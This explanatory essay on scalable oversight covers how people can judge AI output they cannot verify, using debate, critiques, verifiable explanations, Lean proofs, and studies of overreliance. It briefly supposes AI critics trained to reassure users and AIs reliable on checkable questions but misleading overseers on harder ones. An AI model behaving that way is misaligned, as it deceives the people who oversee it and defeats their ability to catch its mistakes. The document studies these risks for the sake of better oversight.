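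One such judgment is how well a laboratory test predicts what an AI will do once it has real opportunities to cause harm. Another is how to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a weakness. Suppose ten research papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a new AI is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 1,024, and an overseer who started at even odds should be 99.9% confident that the AI is safe.

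But perhaps all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI models work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way. The overseer's confidence should then be

0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.95

The chance that the AI is dangerous is now about 5% instead of 0.1%, even though no paper misreported its own results. Goldman makes the same point about experts who follow one another, but here the overseer may not know that the papers share an assumption.

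Patients, like overseers, sometimes face disputes between experts, for instance about whether to operate. But a patient's decision usually concerns one person, and doctors have records of what happened to earlier patients. Overseers lack such records, which makes their position harder. This lack also limits what sandwiching can show, because experts can score only the questions on which they mostly agree.

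Bowkis and colleagues argue this but do not test it in an experiment. They accept that dividing a hard judgment into smaller ones would still help if the smaller ones were easier, and they leave open how often they are in safety research.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics has much clearer standards. Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as an example of a task where experts reliably agree. But AI has begun to produce mathematics faster than experts can check it.

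On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that some results might contain errors.

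OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two relied. Counting the three papers as separate successes would therefore have been a mistake, which makes them a small example of the shared weakness that worries Bowkis and colleagues. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

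Some of the remaining papers are hard even for specialists to read. In Superinteressante's *"Matematicalipse"?*, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's released models, about the results. Its reply described at least one prominent result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. A reader who can't follow the proof has no way to tell whether this is right.

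Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. To see why the failures matter, suppose the model proved 350 of the 4,000 results correctly and wrote faulty proofs for the other 3,650. A reviewer who passed every correct proof and caught 99% of the faulty ones would still let about 37 through, so nearly one in ten of the published proofs would be wrong.

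Mathematicians' immediate difficulty with the manuscripts is that there are so many and they are poorly written. Given enough time, experts could probably settle whether most of the proofs are correct, so mathematicians aren't yet in the position of someone overseeing superhuman AI.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step, without relying on a human reader's patience. If the check succeeds, the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it, so an overseer doesn't have to trust the AI or understand the argument.

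The overseer still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a Lean file mistakenly defined every odd number as prime, the computer would accept a very short proof, because every even number is the sum of two odd ones. The proof would be valid, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

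Checking a statement and its definitions takes an overseer much less work than checking a thousand-page proof. Anyone who remembers what a prime is could catch the mistake in the Goldbach example. But in advanced mathematics, very few people may be able to tell whether a formal statement matches the famous problem named in a paper's title.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. It released a paper along with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician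 who studied the paper because Lean had verified "the proof" would have been reading an argument that the computer had not checked.

In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who at first kept it private while they checked it. After the committee released the Lean code, a hostile blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objected that the code proves only "weak existence". The official description of the prize problem excludes weak existence unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. If the objection is right, OpenAI's description of the Lean proof could be misleading even if the proof is flawless.

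A successful check also doesn't establish whether a result is new or important. Scientific American reports that the key step in one earlier OpenAI result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

In late November, Infobae still reported that only about 42% of the main results in the October collection had Lean proofs. The three withdrawn papers had none, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. The institute that awards the Navier–Stokes prize has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The Yang–Mills committee has now released the full proof and its own assessments. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a second critical post, describes the assessments as mainly checking that the Lean code agrees with the written claims, and as highly incomplete for the parts that go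 beyond the basic theory.

Lay readers had an even harder time learning what experts had confirmed. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that an advisory group OpenAI had consulted had confirmed the breakthroughs. But Mediafax reports that the group said its involvement did not validate the results.

Neither the patient with the headache nor the overseer of safety research has a proof checker like Lean. No program can check whether a laboratory test reliably predicts how an AI will behave in the world, because nobody knows how to state that question formally.

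### Learning from an imperfect model

Despite these limits, experiments on current models can show that a method doesn't work before anyone has to depend on it. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that these models differ from future ones in many important ways, but argue that researchers can still gain experience with many of the same difficulties. They add that debate partly makes up for the lack of deceptive models, because even a normally helpful AI has to make the best case it can for a wrong answer. This didn't work in the experiment at New York University, where the AIs were bad at defending falsehoods.

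Bowkis and colleagues also recommend testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can supervise and non-experts can't, which is the idea behind sandwiching. They suggest using finished research projects as well, if the results came out after the AI's training data ends. These projects involved difficult judgments, and researchers now know how they turned out.

Failures in these tests are often more informative than successes. Suppose a method good enough for superhuman AI would pass a test today 95% of the time, and a method that will later fail would pass 60% of the time because today's test is easier. If researchers start out 50% confident that a method is good enough, a pass should raise their confidence to only about 61%, while a failure should lower it to about 11%.

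The example assumes that a good method rarely fails today, which isn't always true. Debate helped judges when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did, so the debaters may have been the problem. Better models may fix failures of this kind, but they are less likely to fix those that come from the judge. For example, participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues gained confidence from searches that found nothing.

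## Can tools made for overseers help ordinary users?

A lay user can't retrain an AI, but several of the tools researchers designed for overseers don't require retraining. A user can repeat a question in a fresh conversation, ask a second AI to argue the other side, or request a critique. They can also ask for an answer that is easy to check, or work through a series of small checks.

An invented example shows what each tool might reveal. A woman's three-year-old washing machine stops draining. She gives an AI the manufacturer's guarantee and asks whether it covers the repair. The AI says yes, because the guarantee lasts five years. But a clause on page six limits the guarantee to two years for buyers who did not register the machine within 28 days, and she never registered hers.

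Asking again takes her about a minute. If one reply mentions registration and another doesn't, she knows something needs checking. But asking again won't help if the AI overlooks the clause every time. In *Confirmation bias*, lay people who had learned this technique still did worse than if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

### Hearing both sides

A second AI told to argue against the claim would have a reason to look for exclusions, and would probably find page six. The woman could arrange this with two chatbots, or with two requests to one. She would then have to read both arguments and choose between them. In Rahman and colleagues' study, where debates helped people judge claims about COVID-19, sessions lasted about 11 minutes, a long time to spend on a household question.

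*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested a quicker version without rebuttals. Eighty people recruited online each judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and made them as misleading as possible. ChatGPT alone was right about 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly when ChatGPT's answer was right and when it was wrong.

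| What people saw | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's answer and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| ChatGPT's explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |

People who read an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for people who read passages. The two groups were about equally accurate overall (74% and 73%). But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

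Showing people arguments for both sides reduced this problem. Compared with a single explanation, it raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it by 14 points on the claims ChatGPT got right. Over 100 claims, people would catch about five more of ChatGPT's mistakes but misjudge about 11 more of the claims it got right. At these rates, two-sided arguments would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time.

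One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT argued for the claim by repeating that he ranked third, and against it by stating that he ranked fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which is right. People most often chose whichever argument seemed stronger. In about a quarter of cases, they noticed that both arguments supported the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. That clue may be rarer with newer models that argue better.

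The experiment had only 16 people per condition and used a model from 2023, but a similar pattern appears among weak AI judges. According to *Confirmation bias*, Kenton and colleagues found that debate about a model's own answer did not consistently make these judges more accurate than open consultancy did, but it did help when the model was wrong.

Hearing the other side later can also help. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

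### Asking for a critique

The woman could paste the AI's answer into another chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. This takes one message and a minute or two of reading. A good critic would point her to the clause on page six, which she could read to confirm the objection. But the chatbot might instead invent an exclusion, or find nothing wrong and leave her more confident in a wrong answer.

The main evidence that critiques help comes from OpenAI's own tests of CriticGPT, in which experienced programmers used the critiques. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test with ordinary people. The 162 participants saw answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, and another saw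 the three most relevant paragraphs. The third group saw only an AI's explanation and was told that "a different AI" would check the answer.

The supposedly different AI was the same model that had produced the answers. The researchers had also told it to justify each answer, but it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
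| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows are calculations from the published averages. They combine the earlier formula for a judge's accuracy with

share of answers accepted = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − r)

where a and r are again the shares of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected.

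People with the AI explanation accepted 86.5% of all answers, which gives an a of about 98% and an r of about 40%. They missed most of the mistakes, but their overall accuracy was not significantly lower than the other groups'. They also trusted the AI more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, versus 4.1 for people with the full article.

All three groups beat the 70% they would have scored by accepting everything. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, and people had accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as before, the group with AI explanations would have been the most accurate, at about 92%, compared with about 89% for the full article and about 84% for the three paragraphs. A user who mainly wants right answers from a good AI might therefore choose the explanation, while an overseer who needs to find the AI's mistakes would do better with the article or the paragraphs.

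### Answers written to be checked

The woman could also ask the AI to list every condition in the guarantee, quote the wording and state what it has assumed about her. If the list includes "You registered the machine within 28 days", she can see at once that the assumption is false. She doesn't need a second AI, and reading the list might take two minutes. A user can only ask for such answers, but a developer could make them more reliable by training a model to write them, as Kirchner and colleagues did with mathematics.

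*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. An explanation may describe the AI's reasoning accurately without helping people do this. For example, an AI might highlight the words that led it to classify a film review as positive. The highlighted words may be positive, but the reader can't tell from them whether the rest of the review is scathing.

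Their example of a useful explanation is a path through a maze. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. But a bad route does not show that the maze has no way out. The guarantee is similar, since quoting a clause can prove that a condition exists but not that there are no others.

When people can recognise right answers, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who identifies images correctly 80% of the time, with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise answers alone, their accuracy is

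0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies and checked whether people working with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They had in all five cases where the AI's explanations allowed verification, but in only three of the 24 where the explanations did not. In those three, people working with the AI also outperformed both when they saw only its recommendations and confidence.

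The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the studies' results. One of their five successes is the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, but Recchia and colleagues later questioned how much its participants had gained on the exam questions by checking the model.

The experiment by Si and colleagues only partly supports Fok and Weld's argument. People with explanations alone scored below ChatGPT's 78%, which fits their argument. But people who read the Wikipedia passages scored only 73%, partly because they misread the evidence, even though the passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. Adding the explanation to the passages brought accuracy to roughly 77%, calculated from the table.

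The results from Irons and colleagues fit better, since people who could check answers against a short article or paragraphs did clearly better than if they had accepted every answer. But so did the group that saw only an AI's explanation. This may be because the explanation sometimes openly contradicted the answer, which gave readers a second opinion even if they couldn't verify it. The two experiments suggest that verification matters a great deal but takes time and skill, and that an explanation can occasionally help without it.

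### A guided series of small checks

In a guided review, the woman would answer one small question at a time. An app might ask for the date on her receipt, then whether she had registered the machine, then whether anyone had tried to repair it. With 12 conditions at 30 seconds each, she would finish in six minutes. The registration question would expose the mistake even if she had never heard of the clause.

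If the AI writes the list, it may leave out the same clause it overlooked in its answer. A manufacturer or consumer organisation could write one list for everyone who owns the machine, but nobody can do this for every question that people ask a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues, who calculated how many checks such a review needs, say that each application needs its own evidence of how often a check passes a false claim and how often people carry it out wrongly. They have not yet tested such a review with people.

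### Thinking before seeing the answer

Any of these tools can fail if the user doesn't think about what it shows. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. People either had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it to appear, or make their own decision first, which they could change after seeing the advice.

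The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a healthier replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient.

| Condition | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
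| Designs that made people think first | 57% | 27% |

Making people think first more than tripled their success on the meals the AI got wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Their accuracy across all meals barely changed, so they probably followed good advice slightly less often. All the groups scored well below the 75% they could have reached by always accepting the AI's choice of ingredient.

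Participants also found immediate advice less complex than the designs that made them think. Those who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that picks the design users say they prefer could easily end up with one that makes the AI's mistakes harder to notice.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, used a similar procedure in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players. The human members of each team agreed on an answer before they saw suggestions from two AIs. People and AIs together did better than either did alone on questions written so that they would have different strengths. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. The AIs' stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right when people and AI disagreed.

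These players knew a lot about quiz subjects. If the woman with the washing machine only guesses before asking two chatbots, she may end up believing whichever one agrees with her, so she would do better to spend the time reading the guarantee.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

The experiments so far are small and use very different tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured each difference in performance by Hedges' g, which is roughly

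g = (average with both − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

A g of 0.5 means performance was half a standard deviation better than in the comparison group. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people alone identified fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better also know better when to overrule the AI. Lay users often lack that knowledge, and overseers of superhuman AI will lack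 it too.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also allowed a comparison with AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the exact figures may contain errors.

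In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The newer finding is exploratory. It also does not show that explanations help people recognise mistakes, because if an AI is better than its user, anything that makes the user agree with it more often will raise the user's score.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment that separates these possibilities. The AI was right 75% of the time, and the researchers varied how they broke up and explained its advice. For each percentage point by which people accepted more right advice, they rejected about 0.88 points less of the wrong advice. If they had simply become more agreeable, the figure would have been 1. The net effect on accuracy is still positive, because right advice was three times as common:

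0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.53

People would gain about half a percentage point of accuracy for each extra percentage point of correct advice they accepted, even though they would become worse at catching mistakes.

*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, although this finding too is exploratory. The woman's question can be split this way, since the AI can search the guarantee for conditions but only she knows whether she registered the machine.

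### Tools already on sale

Irons and colleagues note that Perplexity and Google link their AI answers to the original sources, and that Elicit, a research tool, shows the passages that best match an answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Consensus, another research tool, and the "Double-check response" feature of Google's Gemini display evidence beside the answer. Both teams tested interfaces they had built, not these products, so their results show how people use sources and explanations in general, but not how often a particular product catches a mistake.

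Giving users a link doesn't ensure that they read the source. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open the evidence in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. However, people who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations, and the least suspicious users probably most need to look at the evidence.

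None of this evidence is about a finished product in which two AIs debate each other. Users can ask a chatbot for an opposing argument, but they have to think of doing so, usually when the first answer already seems satisfactory.

A built-in critic would be more convenient, but the same company would control both the answer and its criticism. A critic that shares the first AI's mistakes adds almost no evidence by agreeing, like Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. The company may also prefer a critic that rarely objects, because objections slow people down and make the product look unreliable. If the company trained the critic on users' ratings, the critic might learn to reassure them. A user can reduce these risks by choosing a critic from another company, though the two models may still share some errors. In the washing machine case, reading the guarantee is a better check than asking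 a third chatbot.

### Whether a check is worth the effort

Checking costs time, and most answers from a good AI will turn out to be right. Suppose that a wrong answer about the guarantee would leave the woman with a £90 call-out charge, that the AI is right 90% of the time on such questions, and that a five-minute check catches half of its mistakes. The check then saves her an average of

0.10 × 0.5 × £90 = £4.50

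If she phones the manufacturer, she may wait ten minutes, but she could catch nearly all the mistakes and save about £9 on average. When a reliable human answer is that easy to get, there is little reason to run a debate between two AIs first.

If she only wants to know what the code on the machine's display means, she can reasonably accept the AI's answer. A mistake would do little harm, and she would probably discover it soon. Fok and Weld argue that such decisions should be judged by what the person making them could have known at the time. Someone who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly by accepting advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the AI turns out to be wrong. But if she smells burning from the machine, she should call an electrician. The AI can't inspect the wiring, and the possible harm is too great for her to decide by what she would save on average.

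The student never told the AI that the headache had come on suddenly, so more checking would not necessarily have helped. Two AIs could have debated the incomplete description at length without mentioning a haemorrhage. A critic might have asked which other symptoms would change the advice, and a guided series of questions could have included how quickly the pain began. A checking tool for patients would need to look for missing facts as well as wrong answers.

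A failed check can also leave a user worse off than no check. If the woman asks a critic to look for mistakes and it finds none, she may feel she has been careful and so not read page six.

### What overseers can learn from users

The studies of users suggest that a developer should not choose a checking tool because evaluators like it, work faster with it or feel more confident. In both the meal and animal-article experiments, the more comfortable design let more mistakes through. Overall accuracy can also hide missed mistakes, so developers need to plant errors and count how many of them evaluators catch.

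Developers could also watch how evaluators work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes 77 people who worked on three tasks with an AI that gave them planted misinformation. Those who resisted the misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the AI's response and then work more independently, while those who accepted it kept going back to the AI's responses. Developers could use such patterns to choose which judgments to review again, although careful evaluators may also reread an answer when the task is hard.

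Evaluators need to find out when they have been wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an AI for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the AI which answers to argue for. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so participants had not learned to distrust an AI that was wrong in all five conversations.

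Bowman and colleagues may therefore have kept their participants from trusting the model too much by showing them the correct answers. A developer can supply similar feedback by including questions with known answers in evaluators' work. This also gives evaluators the kind of track record that Goldman valued.

An AI's good record can mislead people, however. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants whose AI had been right four times in a row were persuaded more often than chance when it argued for a false answer to the fifth question. An overseer can give feedback only on questions whose answers somebody knows, and an AI could be reliable on all of those but still mislead its overseer on harder ones.
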